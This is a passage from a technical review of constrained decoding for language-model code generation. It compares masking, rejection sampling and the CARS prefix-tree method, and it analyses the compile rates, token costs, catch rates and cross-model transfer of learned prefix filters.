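Masking gives a different result. The software still picks A 60% of the time, because the filter allows A by itself. The filter blocks X only after the software has picked A, which leaves Y. AY therefore ends up at 60% and B at 40%, although the model originally gave B a higher probability than AY.

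*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly masking can distort the results in real code. In its example, a user wants the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model gives a probability of 57.44% to `torch.matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, and 19.21% to the correct `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. It gives only 0.20% to `torch.matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself. With masking, `matrix_power` became the most likely result, at 57.70%. The software allowed the token `matrix` because some legal names begin with it. After `matrix_`, the model gave 99.59% to `rank`, but the software blocked it, and `power` was the most likely option left. Removing only `matrix_rank` and rescaling everything else equally would have raised `linalg.matrix_rank` to about 45% and `matrix_power` to about 0.5%.

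In general, masking produces a legal output w with probability

P(w) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

where mᵢ is the total probability of the legal tokens at step i. Rejection sampling divides every legal output by the same number, so their ratios survive. Masking divides each output by a different number and favors those that pass through a point where nearly everything the model wanted was illegal. After `matrix_`, the legal tokens had at most 0.41% between them, and dividing by that multiplies a probability by more than 240.

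*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect with a test in which the model has to write five random binary digits. The rule permits 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 permitted strings, so 00000 should appear about once in 17 attempts. Under masking it appears about half the time, because the first digit is 0 about half the time and the remaining digits must then also be 0.

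The distortion also makes code less correct. Li and colleagues took 1,000 Python files from GitHub and asked models to fill in a call to the TensorFlow library. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B named the right function in 35.6% of files with masking and in 49.3% with their own method, which enforces the same rule but corrects for the distortion.

### The tree of banned prefixes

Kim and colleagues avoid the distortion with constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), which Parys and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. CARS is rejection sampling with a memory. For a prefix u, let p(u) be the probability that the model, continuing from u, finishes an output that doesn't begin with any banned prefix. If u itself begins with a banned prefix, p(u) is 0. If no banned prefix extends u, p(u) is 1. In between, the value follows from the values one token further on:

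p(u) = Σₐ P(ua | u) × p(ua)

The sum runs over all tokens a, and ua is the prefix u followed by a. The software then draws the next token with the adjusted probability

R(ua | u) = P(ua | u) × p(ua) / p(u)

Only prefixes that lead towards a ban need a stored value. They form a tree with the empty text at its root and one branch per token. When the software bans a new prefix, it sets that prefix's value to 0 and lowers the values of the prefixes on the path back to the root.

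In the example with A and B, banning AX sets p(AX) to 0, while p(AY) and p(B) stay at 1. This gives p(A) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the value of p at the root is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The adjusted probability of A is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.43, and that of B is 0.57. After A, the software always draws Y. Plain rejection sampling gives the same proportions, but it sometimes generates AX and has to try again.

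*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that the ideal weight for a prefix is the probability that its continuation will be valid. Nobody can compute this directly, because it would require summing over all continuations. CARS starts by assuming that every continuation is valid, then lowers its estimate as it finds invalid ones.

The software starts again after the first rejection because it has already drawn A with the old probability of 0.6, and A should now have 0.43. Li and colleagues found a correction that takes less computation. It keeps A with probability 0.43/0.6, or about 71%, and otherwise switches to B. In their PyTorch example, the probability of `matrix` should fall from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the software keeps that token less than 1% of the time. It usually keeps the earlier text when the blocked tokens had only a small share of the probability.

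### What exactness means with imperfect filters

Parys and colleagues prove two theorems about CARS. The first is that it samples exactly, so valid outputs appear in the same proportions as under plain rejection sampling. An attempt produces any output w that isn't banned with probability P(w)/p(root), where p(root) is the total probability of the outputs not yet banned. Dividing by the same number leaves their proportions unchanged. Each new ban lowers p(root), so the chance that an attempt succeeds can only rise. If 27.5% of a model's outputs are valid, as for Qwen2.5-14B in MLIR, and the bans have removed invalid outputs worth half the total probability, then 55% of attempts succeed.

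By the second theorem, each attempt removes, on average, no more probability than the one before it. A developer can therefore freeze the tree to save memory once progress slows, and the samples remain exact.

Sampling is exact only if the sampler discards an attempt after it fails. An earlier method by Park and colleagues keeps a similar tree but masks tokens within each attempt. Parys and colleagues point out that this earlier method reaches the right distribution only in the limit, and that its early samples can be badly skewed.

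The theorem also assumes that the software bans only dead ends and accepts only valid outputs, and learned filters satisfy neither condition. With filters, CARS samples exactly from the set F of outputs on which no filter fires at any point, and an output o in F appears with probability P(o)/P(F). F leaves out some valid programs and includes some invalid ones. Suppose that 30 of every 100 unconstrained samples are valid, and that the filters fire on 50 of the invalid samples and one of the valid ones. Of the 49 that remain, 29 are valid, so the share of valid programs rises from 30% to 59%. Running the loop longer doesn't raise this share, and it never produces a valid program that a filter rejects.

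The published loop returns an output as soon as the model finishes without triggering a filter. It doesn't run the checker on the finished program, and some of the filtered programs in Kim and colleagues' tests still fail to compile. A developer with a compiler can add it as a last step, ban any output that fails to compile, and start again. Every returned program would then compile, but each error the filters missed would mean discarding a complete attempt.

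### Banning what the model has not yet tried

When an attempt fails, full CARS bans the prefix that failed. At every position the attempt passed through, it also tests each token the model could have written instead and bans those that lead to a dead end. It runs these tests even when the attempt succeeds. Adaptive rejection sampling, the older method that CARS extends, bans only the failed prefix.

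Parys and colleagues illustrate the difference with sums such as `1+0+1`, in which single digits and plus signs must alternate. If the model writes `0++`, the older method bans `0++`, which removes about 9% of the total probability in their example. CARS also bans outputs that start with a plus sign or have a digit directly after the first digit, and removes more than 60%. On one programming task, a single query to the grammar ruled out 128,255 of the 128,256 possible first tokens for Llama3.1-8B.

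Kim and colleagues say they use CARS, but their loop as printed bans only the prefix that triggered a filter, which makes it the older method with filters added. The loop also starts each call with an empty tree and returns one output per call. In the TypeScript test, where each model wrote ten programs per problem, failed attempts at the first program would therefore not help in generating the second. Kim and colleagues present the loop as a high-level description, and the actual software may retain more information.

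Skipping the untried tokens saves computation. A grammar can produce its list of legal next tokens quickly, but a prefix filter is an arbitrary Python function that has to run once for each candidate token. With 20 filters and the vocabulary of Llama3.1-8B, that would be about 2.6 million calls at every position. Parys and colleagues note that CARS stays exact when some tests are skipped. A developer could therefore test only the few dozen most probable tokens and get much of the benefit.

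How much the missing bans matter depends on where the error occurs. The blank-space filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B fires on the first token, so once it rejects a line break, the tree rules out every output for that prompt that begins with the same token. A different blank token must be rejected separately, but that also discards only one token.

The tree helps much less with the softmax filter, because it stores exact text. Banning a program that reaches `torch.aten.softmax` on line 5 doesn't block a program with a different line 2 that reaches the same operator. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs contain the operator, spread evenly over 1,000 different openings. One ban lowers the chance of the error from 30% to 29.98%. The filter detects the error every time, but the tree hardly reduces how often the model makes it. Testing untried tokens wouldn't help much either, since it covers only positions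 that some attempt has reached.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness. Banning failures one by one works when a few sequences account for most of the error, but it becomes slow when there are many, because the method has to discover each one separately. Parys and colleagues say CARS struggles mainly when there are many unlikely errors with no common prefix. So one rule can cover hundreds of a model's failures, which is the kind of concentration that matters for learning filters, even when those failures are scattered across the tree.

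### How much the tree saves

Parys and colleagues tested CARS with grammars. A grammar can list the legal next tokens, so their results show what the full method can do. In one experiment, Llama3.1-8B had to write a syntactically valid SQL query for each of 1,034 questions. The table gives the total number of attempts and the share of questions for which the query returned the right answer.

| Method | Attempts | Correct queries |
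|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection sampling | 2,126 | 57.6% |
| Banning only failed prefixes | 1,435 | 57.4% |
| CARS | 1,146 | 57.8% |
| Masking | 1,034 | 52.5% |

The three exact methods are equally accurate, as the theory predicts. Masking is about five percentage points less accurate, but it never needs a second attempt.

The tree saves attempts only on the minority of prompts where a model fails repeatedly. It is empty at the first attempt, so CARS and plain rejection should fail equally often there. CARS made only 112 further attempts, so at most about 112 questions failed the first time. Plain rejection made 1,092 further attempts on roughly the same questions, or nearly ten for each. The saving was smaller for a stronger model, Llama3.1-70B, which needed 1,064 attempts with CARS and 1,193 without it.

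The methods differ more when the rules are harder. When Llama3.1-8B had to write XML files of a prescribed form without seeing the grammar, CARS collected 100 valid files in about 440 attempts. Neither plain rejection nor the older adaptive method collected that many in 2,000. But when the rule required a line that the model almost never wrote, fewer than one in a thousand CARS attempts succeeded.

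Maintaining the tree took about 4% of the running time. Memory use was typically a few hundred megabytes, though it reached 285 gigabytes on one planning task. Parys and colleagues estimate that freezing the tree after 100 samples would have limited memory use on that task to about 2.5 gigabytes and preserved at least 70% of the improvement.

### The cost of starting again

Counting attempts treats a failure at the first token like a failure at the last, but the tokens they waste differ greatly. Let r be the probability that a filter rejects an attempt, ℓ the average number of tokens written before a rejection, and L the average length of an accepted output. If r stays the same from one attempt to the next, the chance of exactly k rejections before a success is rᵏ × (1 − r), and the average number of rejections is r/(1 − r). The expected number of tokens for one accepted output is therefore

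L + (r / (1 − r)) × ℓ

For an output of 200 tokens, this gives:

| Attempts rejected | Rejected at token 1 | Rejected at token 100 | Rejected at token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 201 | 300 | 400 |
| 80% | 204 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 219 | 2,100 | 4,000 |

An error at the first token adds almost no computation, even if the model makes it 19 times out of 20, while an error at the end takes as much computation as rejection sampling without filters. Llama3.1-8B makes late errors of this kind when it adds English explanations after its functions. ℓ can then exceed L, because the rejected attempt contains the complete function plus the start of the explanation.

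The tree lowers r as it grows. A few bans can eliminate early errors, so the formula overstates the overhead they cause. For late errors, r barely changes, so the formula is close to the true overhead.

Restarting from the first token after each rejection becomes much less efficient as programs get longer. Suppose a filter has a 0.5% chance of firing at each token. For a 200-token program, 63% of attempts fail, after 84 tokens on average, and getting one accepted program takes about 345 generated tokens. It would take 545 if a compiler rejected only finished programs. With the filter, the total rises to about 1,285 tokens for a 400-token program and 10,800 for an 800-token program. Restarting works for the short functions in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but at this error rate it would be impractical for a long source file. A developer would have to generate the file in pieces or go back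 only part of the way, as Li and colleagues do.

The published loop also has no limit on the number of attempts. If the filters reject nearly everything a model writes for some prompt, the loop can run almost indefinitely, so a working system needs a cap and a fallback to return when it reaches the cap.

Like masking, CARS needs the model's next-token probabilities, which an API that returns only text doesn't provide. The filters need only the text, so if the API streams its output, a developer can run them on it, cancel the request when one rejects the text so far, and send the prompt again. The accepted outputs follow the same distribution as with CARS, although the model may repeat a mistake it has just made.

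The tree works for only one prompt, because a different prompt changes all its probabilities. It is most useful for generating many outputs from the same prompt, such as test files for a database engine. A programmer who asks for one function and gets it on the first or second attempt gains almost nothing from the tree. In that case, nearly all the benefit comes from stopping bad attempts early.

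## What filtering does to the programs, and what it costs

Weak models write many more programs that compile when learned filters are running. The table shows the clearest of Kim and colleagues' results after three rounds of learning.

| Task | Model | Valid without filters | Valid with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.0% | 70.0% |
| MLIR | Qwen2.5-14B | 27.5% | 71.0% |
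| SQL | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.2% | 37.8% |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 67.5% |

The first row is the main result, a rise of 54 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives it as "over 60%". The last increase is not statistically significant, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was the only SQL model to gain significantly.

Qwen2.5-14B's rise was the largest in MLIR. Grammar-constrained decoding did poorly on the same task because it can't exclude undefined operators. In TypeScript, 95.0% of Gemma3-12B's programs already compiled without filtering, and the few filters learned from its failures were rarely triggered.

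### Why filtered programs still fail

The filters miss some errors, and for Qwen2.5-14B in MLIR, the compile rate after filtering can be estimated from the share they catch. On average, 27.5 of every 100 unfiltered programs compile and 72.5 don't. The model's filters catch 84.8% of the failures, which leaves about 11. If the filters reject no valid programs, 27.5 of the remaining 38.5 compile, or 71.4%, close to the 71.0% that Kim and colleagues measured.

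The same calculation overestimates how many programs compile for Qwen2.5-1.5B in TypeScript. Its filters fire on 99.3% of its unfiltered failures, so about 96% of the filtered programs should compile, but only 70% do. False rejections may explain part of the gap. A more likely cause is that the MLIR test repeats one task, while the TypeScript test requires ten programs for each of 50 problems, some of which are far too hard for the model. Suppose that for one problem 1% of the model's outputs compile, 2% contain an error that no filter catches, and the filters reject the other 97%. The software then needs about 33 attempts to get an output past the filters, and two out of three such outputs don't compile. On problems like this, filtering takes many attempts and mostly replaces common errors with rare ones.

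With Llama3.1-8B in TypeScript, new errors also replaced old ones from round to round, but the filters still raised its compile rate significantly overall. The model had no significant gain in SQL, because the synthesizer found no acceptable filter for errors such as `results.status`.

### Compiling and solving the problem

For TypeScript, Kim and colleagues also count how many of the 50 test problems each model solves with at least one of its ten programs. With filtering, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 13 to 29. (The paper's main text gives the starting number as 16, but its appendix gives 13 and an increase of 16, which fits the total of 29.) No other model solved more than two additional problems, and in SQL the number of solved questions stayed about the same for every model.

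Counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds hides some of the benefit of filtering. If a model's programs compile half the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail to compile is about one in a thousand. Compile errors therefore rarely stop such a model from solving a problem within ten attempts, and removing them can't increase the number of solved problems much. A programmer who asks for only one program would probably notice a larger improvement, but the paper doesn't give single-attempt results.

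Kim and colleagues cite the solved problems as evidence that the filters don't just push models towards trivial functions that compile. That is reasonable for TypeScript, but the MLIR task accepts any function that compiles. A model could therefore improve its MLIR score by writing simpler functions, and the task has no second measure that would reveal this.

Other work on MLIR shows that many valid programs can still be wrong. *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026) tests a different way of constraining MLIR output, on tasks with known answers. On ten linear-algebra tasks, eight of the generated programs passed the structural checks, but only two gave the expected output. Five more did so once the test accepted the inputs and outputs that each program declared. Those five contained the right computation but would not have worked with the code meant to call them.

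Constraints can also reduce the number of programs that work, even when more of them compile. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) retested the TypeScript type checker of Mündler and colleagues on six models. At the highest sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices most random, the checker raised CodeLlama-34B's compile rate from 85.5% to 92.0%, but the share of programs that passed their tests did not change significantly (40.8% to 39.4%). In nearly all the other settings, the share that passed fell significantly.

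One reason is that the checker rejects code that compiles. It would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints. For example, it doesn't let a program call a function defined further down. When it blocked a call to `isPalindrome` for this reason, the model wrote `isNaN` instead, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers. Learned filters should do much less damage of this kind because of PALLA's 1% limit on false rejections.

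### The cost in tokens

In MLIR, filtering increased the number of tokens per finished program by 60.5% on average. The increase was 31.3% for molecules and 26.5% for summaries. In TypeScript it was about 80% for the two larger Qwen models and close to zero for Gemma3-12B, but far higher for the other two models:

| Model (TypeScript) | Tokens per program, unfiltered | Tokens per program, filtered | Tokens per compiling program, unfiltered | Tokens per compiling program, filtered |
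|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.1 | 467.0 | 288 | 667 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 167.7 | 838.8 | About 370 | At least 839 |

The last two columns are the token counts divided by the compile rates. Kim and colleagues' failure percentages for Llama3.1-8B are consistent with 273 invalid programs out of 500, so about 45% compiled without filters. The figure with filters assumes that every program compiled, which is the best possible case.

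With Llama3.1-8B, filtering uses an extra 671 tokens per program, equal to four complete outputs. This is because the model often adds an English explanation at the end, which causes the filter to discard a function that is already complete.

Filtering Qwen2.5-1.5B uses many extra tokens because the model makes so many mistakes. The blank-space filter adds almost none of these tokens, so most must come from errors further into the program. Part of the tenfold increase probably comes from longer programs, because the unfiltered average includes functions that the model left empty.

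A few prompts can account for much of the extra token use. In the summary task, Qwen2.5-7B used 73.8% more tokens on average, largely because of repeated attempts to include names in summaries of a few conversations. The worst of these conversations took 2,139 tokens per summary, compared with an average of 143 without filtering. A limit on the number of attempts would have prevented this.

### Missing comparisons

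Kim and colleagues compare filtering with single unfiltered programs and, for MLIR and SQL, with a grammar. They mention rejection sampling but don't test it.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B in TypeScript, rejection sampling would have produced more compiling programs from the same number of tokens. Ten filtered programs take 4,670 tokens, and about seven of them compile. The same number of tokens would produce about 101 unfiltered programs, of which about 16 would compile. The model solved 29 problems with ten filtered programs each, but how many it would have solved with 101 unfiltered ones is unknown. The comparison may also overstate the advantage of rejection sampling, because most of the 16 programs would come from easy problems and the compiler would have to check all 101.

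In MLIR, filtering probably takes fewer tokens than resampling. If Qwen2.5-14B's token use rose by the average 60.5%, each compiling program took as many tokens as 2.3 unfiltered programs, compared with 3.6 for resampling. Filtering saves tokens only if it multiplies the compile rate by more than it multiplies the tokens per program. It also helps when the checker is slow or unavailable during use, because the filters run without it.

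The other missing comparison is with repair from compiler messages. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested repair with seven recent models on two difficult kinds of Rust task: translating libraries from C, and using library functions that had recently changed. On average, 65.9% of the models' first programs failed to compile. Repair, with up to 15 or 20 attempts, reduced this to 20.7% but increased the time per task by 283%.

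Repair also made more programs work. On the translation tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests 32.0% of the time without compiler messages and 61.0% with them. The smallest model, a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, rose from 8.3% to 30.3%. The models in the filter experiments are about the same size, so they might also have benefited from repair. An error message shows the model what to fix, whereas a filter only makes it start again.

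### What this implies for stronger models

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, filters did little for models whose outputs were already valid more than about 80% of the time. This was true of Gemma3-12B in TypeScript and in the summary task, where 98.2% of its unfiltered summaries leaked nothing. Collecting enough failures to learn from also takes many programs when failures are rare. A model that fails 1% of the time has to write about 5,000 programs to produce 50 failures.

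No published study appears to have tested learned prefix filters on models much stronger than these five. The closest evidence is about grammars. Biagiola and colleagues asked three models to write files in TOML, a configuration file format, and counted how often the output exactly matched the reference answer. A complete grammar raised the share of exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma-2-2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B stayed at 62.5% because it already made almost no syntax errors.

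A bad rule hurt the strongest of the three models most. When Biagiola and colleagues changed the grammar to forbid the space that TOML allows before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. Gemma-2-2B fell only to 28.6%. PALLA would easily catch a rule this bad, because the rule would reject nearly every valid file the model writes. But the result shows how much a strong model, which has little to gain from the constraint, can lose when a rule forbids harmless formatting it normally uses.

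A model's skill also depends on the language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with and without a grammar. In C++, the grammar raised the share of programs that compiled from 48.4% to only 49.6%. In Bython, a little-used variant of Python with braces and semicolons, it raised the share of syntactically correct programs from 13.0% to 72.0%, and the share that passed their tests from 10.8% to 46.9%. So filters might still help a capable model with a language it has rarely seen.

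On ordinary software work, though, compile errors make up only a small share of the strongest models' failures. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark of long software upgrades, only 5 (4%) of the 136 classified failures of Claude Opus 4.7 were build errors, compared with 32% for Kimi K2.6, a weaker model. Even a perfect filter against compile errors could have prevented very few of Opus 4.7's failures. Compile errors and incorrect behavior were closer in number in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and four other models on programs for industrial controllers. Of 6,020 results, 8.65% failed to compile or build, and 12.39% ran but behaved incorrectly.

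Strong models still fail to compile on hard tasks. In the Rust experiments of Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, about 52% of Claude Opus 4.8's first programs didn't compile, so PALLA would have plenty of failures to learn from, though it's unclear whether a few filters could cover them. The tasks with changed library functions look the most promising, because a model trained on the old version may repeatedly make the same outdated call. A filter could reject that call as soon as it appears, but the model would still have to guess the new one, whereas a compiler message can help the model find it.

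## How many filters there are, and how many errors they catch

PALLA learned 132 TypeScript filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and three of them catch three quarters of the model's failures. A reader could conclude from the first figure alone that the model's mistakes are scattered, or from the second that it repeats the same few. Kim and colleagues report four kinds of count, and their claim that errors cluster depends on which one they mean.

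### Four counts

The size of a filter set is the number of Python functions that PALLA accepted over three rounds. In MLIR, it ranges from 20 for Qwen2.5-7B to 32 for Qwen2.5-14B, with an average of 27. The size depends on how the synthesizer divides the work as well as on the model's mistakes.

A filter fires each time it rejects an attempt. While Qwen2.5-14B produced 500 TypeScript programs for the test, its filter against reassigning a constant fired 645 times. The software starts again after each rejection, so one requested program can trigger the same filter dozens of times.

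The number of times a filter fires is a poor guide to how common an error is. The published percentages imply that only 39 of this model's 500 unfiltered programs failed to compile. If those failures were spread evenly over the 50 problems, all its filters together would have rejected only about 42 attempts. A single very hard problem could explain the higher actual count. If the filter rejected 98.5% of the attempts at one problem, producing the ten programs required for it would take about 650 firings. Without the filter, that problem would add only about ten failures. *Knowledge-Conditioned, Single-Pass LLM Synthesis of Executable Unity Game Scenes* (2026), a study of generated C# scripts, shows a similar effect. It counts every error message, and one model accounts for 76% of the 90,673 messages because its broken scripts produced so many at once.

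The catch rate avoids this problem. It is the share of a model's invalid unconstrained samples on which at least one filter fires, so each invalid sample counts once, however many filters fire on it.

The last figure is the share of the same failures that the three most active filters catch. These are the filters that fired most often during filtered generation, so a different three might catch more. For Gemma3-12B in TypeScript, these three caught none of the failures, while the full set caught one.

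Without filters, 178 of the 200 MLIR programs that Qwen2.5-7B generated failed to compile. The model's 20 MLIR filters catch 132 of these failures, or 74.2%. The three most active filters catch 92, which is 51.7% of the failures and 70% of what the whole set catches. The other 17 catch another 40, and no filter catches the remaining 46. During filtered generation, the 20 filters fired about 390 times.

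Kim and colleagues mix up two of these counts. In one place they say the softmax filter fires on 35.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors, and in another they say it accounts for 35.0% of all filter firings on that model. Their list of active filters gives the filter's share of firings as 33.2%.

### The catch rates

The table gives the rates with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The failure counts are the whole numbers that fit the percentages and the size of the test, since the paper doesn't report the counts themselves.

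| Task | Model | Failures | Caught by all filters (%) | Caught by the three most active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 420 | 99.3 [98.3, 100.0] | 75.2 [71.0, 79.3] |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 115 | 71.3 [63.5, 79.1] | 16.5 [9.6, 23.5] |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 39 | 74.4 [59.0, 87.2] | 35.9 [20.5, 51.3] |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 273 | 94.1 [91.2, 96.7] | 57.5 [51.6, 63.4] |
| | Gemma3-12B | 25 | 4.0 [0.0, 12.0] | 0.0 [0.0, 0.0] |
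| MLIR | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 182 | 74.7 [68.1, 80.8] | 33.5 [26.9, 40.7] |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 178 | 74.2 [67.4, 80.3] | 51.7 [44.4, 59.0] |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 145 | 84.8 [78.6, 90.3] | 40.0 [32.4, 48.3] |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 132 | 49.2 [40.9, 57.6] | 22.0 [15.2, 28.8] |
| | Gemma3-12B | 187 | 64.2 [57.2, 71.1] | 27.3 [21.4, 33.7] |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 75.3 [70.2, 79.9] | 32.1 [27.1, 37.5] |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 148 | 27.0 [20.3, 34.5] | 24.3 [17.6, 31.1] |
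| | Qwen2.5-14B | 78 | 46.2 [34.6, 56.4] | 41.0 [30.8, 52.6] |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 218 | 8.7 [5.0, 12.8] | 5.0 [2.3, 8.3] |
| | Gemma3-12B | 87 | 24.1 [16.1, 33.3] | 24.1 [14.9, 33.3] |

The 74.4% rate for Qwen2.5-14B in TypeScript (29 of 39 failures) is doubtful, because another table in the same paper gives 43.6% (17 of 39). The paper's TypeScript average uses the higher figure. A few other rates also differ between the two tables, but by less than two percentage points.

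### New failures or old ones

Kim and colleagues don't say whether they measured these rates on the failures PALLA had learned from or on new ones. PALLA accepts a filter only if it catches some of the failures it was written for, so a set of filters would have higher rates on the failures it was learned from than on new ones.

For MLIR, the rates must come from the 200-sample test rather than a 50-sample learning round. Qwen2.5-14B's rates are 84.8% and 40.0%, and no total of 50 or fewer failures gives both after rounding. They match 123 and 58 out of 145 failures.

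The widths of the intervals agree. For a share p of n independent samples, a 95% interval is about

2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

wide. For p = 84.8% and n = 145 this gives 11.7 percentage points, exactly the published width. About 36 of 50 learning samples would have failed, and the interval would then be 23 points wide. In SQL, Qwen2.5-1.5B's interval is 9.7 points wide. The formula gives 9.8 for the 299 failures in a test of 400, and about 17 for the 97 or so in a learning round of 130.

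This check can't show whether the TypeScript test also used new samples, because both sets have 500. Gemma3-12B's result suggests that it did, since filters tested on the same failures they were learned from would probably catch more than one in 25.

### How precise the rates are

Gemma3-12B's filters caught one of 25 failures, or 4.0%. Catching two more would have tripled the rate. In the task of summarizing conversations without leaking private data, its filters caught five of nine leaking summaries, or 55.6%.

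The interval of [0.0, 0.0] for Gemma3-12B's top three filters can't be right, because 25 misses don't prove that the filters will never catch anything. Kim and colleagues used the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, and resampling 25 misses always gives 25 misses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small samples and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is 0% to 13.3% for no catches in 25 and 0.7% to 19.5% for one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 samples, which would rule them out for four of the 15 rows in the table. The correction matters little for some of these rows. For 29 catches in 39, for example, the Wilson interval is 58.9% to 85.4%, close to the published one.

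Repeated answers are a bigger concern, because a model's ten outputs for each TypeScript or SQL problem tend to share mistakes. The published intervals apparently ignore this, since their widths match the formula for independent samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error, and so the width of the interval. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes the usual remedy, which is to resample whole problems with all their answers. Qwen2.5-14B's 39 TypeScript failures could come from as few as four problems, which would be little evidence about new ones. MLIR has only one prompt, so its intervals don't have this fault.

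All the intervals also treat the filters as fixed. Because the synthesizer's output varies, a second run of PALLA on the same model would produce a different set with a different catch rate. The paper reports only one set per model and task, so the size of this variation is unknown.

### Do models fail in a few clustered ways?

Kim and colleagues conclude that errors cluster, and that a few filters can catch the clustered ones. Their best evidence is how unevenly the caught errors are spread across filters. If the 20 MLIR filters for Qwen2.5-7B caught equal shares without overlapping, any three would account for 15% of what the set catches, but the three most active account for 70%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in TypeScript, three filters would account for about 2% under an equal split, but the top three account for 76%. For the other four models in MLIR, the top three account for 42% to 47%, compared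 with at most 15% under an equal split. Picking the most active filters after seeing the results inflates these figures slightly, but not enough to explain the differences.

The claim is weaker elsewhere. Llama3.1-8B's MLIR filters miss half of its failures, and the top three catch just 22.0%. Qwen2.5-7B, the best example of clustering in MLIR, is one of the worst in TypeScript, where its top three filters catch 16.5%. In SQL, the full sets for four of the five models catch less than half of the failures. The top three's share of the set's catches can also mislead. For Gemma3-12B in SQL, that share is 100%, but the whole set catches only 24.1% of failures.

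The catch rate depends on both how repetitive a model's errors are and how well PALLA turned the repetition into rules, so a low rate doesn't prove that the errors are scattered. For example, Llama3.1-8B repeatedly uses `results.status` in SQL. This mistake fits the claim, but it lowers the catch rate because PALLA found no acceptable filter for it.

High rates for three filters are also ambiguous, because a filter has no standard size. The softmax filter covers three operator names, but it would still count as one filter if it covered thirty. Qwen2.5-7B's second most active MLIR filter is a collection of miscellaneous unsupported operators. A programmer could even join all 20 of the model's filters with "or" and report that a single filter catches 74.2% of its failures. Splitting the softmax filter into three would make the errors look more scattered, though the model's behavior would be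 the same.

The synthesizer's filters vary in how specific they are. For Qwen2.5-14B's molecules, it wrote a one-line filter that rejects any molecule with three or more carbonyl groups (carbon atoms double-bonded to oxygen atoms). This filter alone triggers on 25.0% of the model's invalid attempts. For Llama3.1-8B, which has a similar weakness, the synthesizer wrote more specific patterns.

A fairer test would sort the failures into categories the synthesizer didn't choose, such as compiler error codes. These codes support the claim for at least one model, since more than half of Qwen2.5-1.5B's TypeScript learning samples failed with TS1005. Studies that classify errors by type also show them concentrated in a few types. *Unreliable in Practice?* attributes most compilation errors to two types, and *COBOLAssist* (2026) finds that errors in model-written COBOL fall into fewer types than those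 in human-written COBOL. But error codes also vary in breadth, and TS1005 covers any missing symbol.

The softmax filter is better evidence than any of these totals because it is so narrow. Three related names, rather than a broad category of errors, account for about a third of Qwen2.5-7B's filter firings in MLIR. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some models repeat a few specific mistakes very often on some tasks, but it doesn't establish that a few mistakes usually account for most of a model's errors.

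### Why a high catch rate can hide a bad filter

The catch rate uses only invalid samples, so it doesn't measure how many valid programs a filter rejects. A function that rejects every prefix has a catch rate of 100%. Making a rule stricter never lowers its catch rate. Biagiola and colleagues altered a TOML grammar to forbid a harmless space. The altered grammar still rejected everything the correct one did, so its catch rate was at least as high, but the strongest model hardly ever produced a correct file with it.

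To measure the harm, one would have to run the same filters on the model's valid unconstrained samples and count how many trigger any filter. PALLA does something like this when it tests each filter during learning, but Kim and colleagues give no such figure for the finished filter sets. The samples already exist, since Qwen2.5-14B wrote 461 valid TypeScript programs in the same unconstrained test that produced its 39 failures.

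That figure would also help explain why the filter against reassigned constants fired 645 times. TypeScript lets a program declare a constant in one block and an ordinary variable of the same name in another. A filter that searches for the name without tracking blocks would reject such a program, and each false rejection would add to the count.

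## Do filters learned from one model catch another model's errors?

A developer who switches models would like to keep the old filters. To test how well this might work, Kim and colleagues ran each model's finished filter set over the invalid unconstrained samples of all five models. The source model is the one whose failures produced the filters, and the target model is the one whose outputs the filters are tested on. Each result is the catch rate of one source model's filters on one target model's failures. The five models give 20 pairs of different source and target models for each task.

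The table gives the average catch rate for models' own filters, the average over the 20 cross-model pairs, and the second divided by the first.

| Task | Own filters | Another model's filters | Ratio, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 68.6% | 65.3% | 0.95 [0.90, 1.01] |
| Summaries | 83.4% | 68.1% | 0.82 [0.75, 0.89] |
| SQL | 36.3% | 22.8% | 0.63 [0.57, 0.70] |
| MLIR | 69.4% | 24.4% | 0.35 [0.32, 0.38] |
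| Molecules | 56.7% | 13.9% | 0.24 [0.22, 0.27] |

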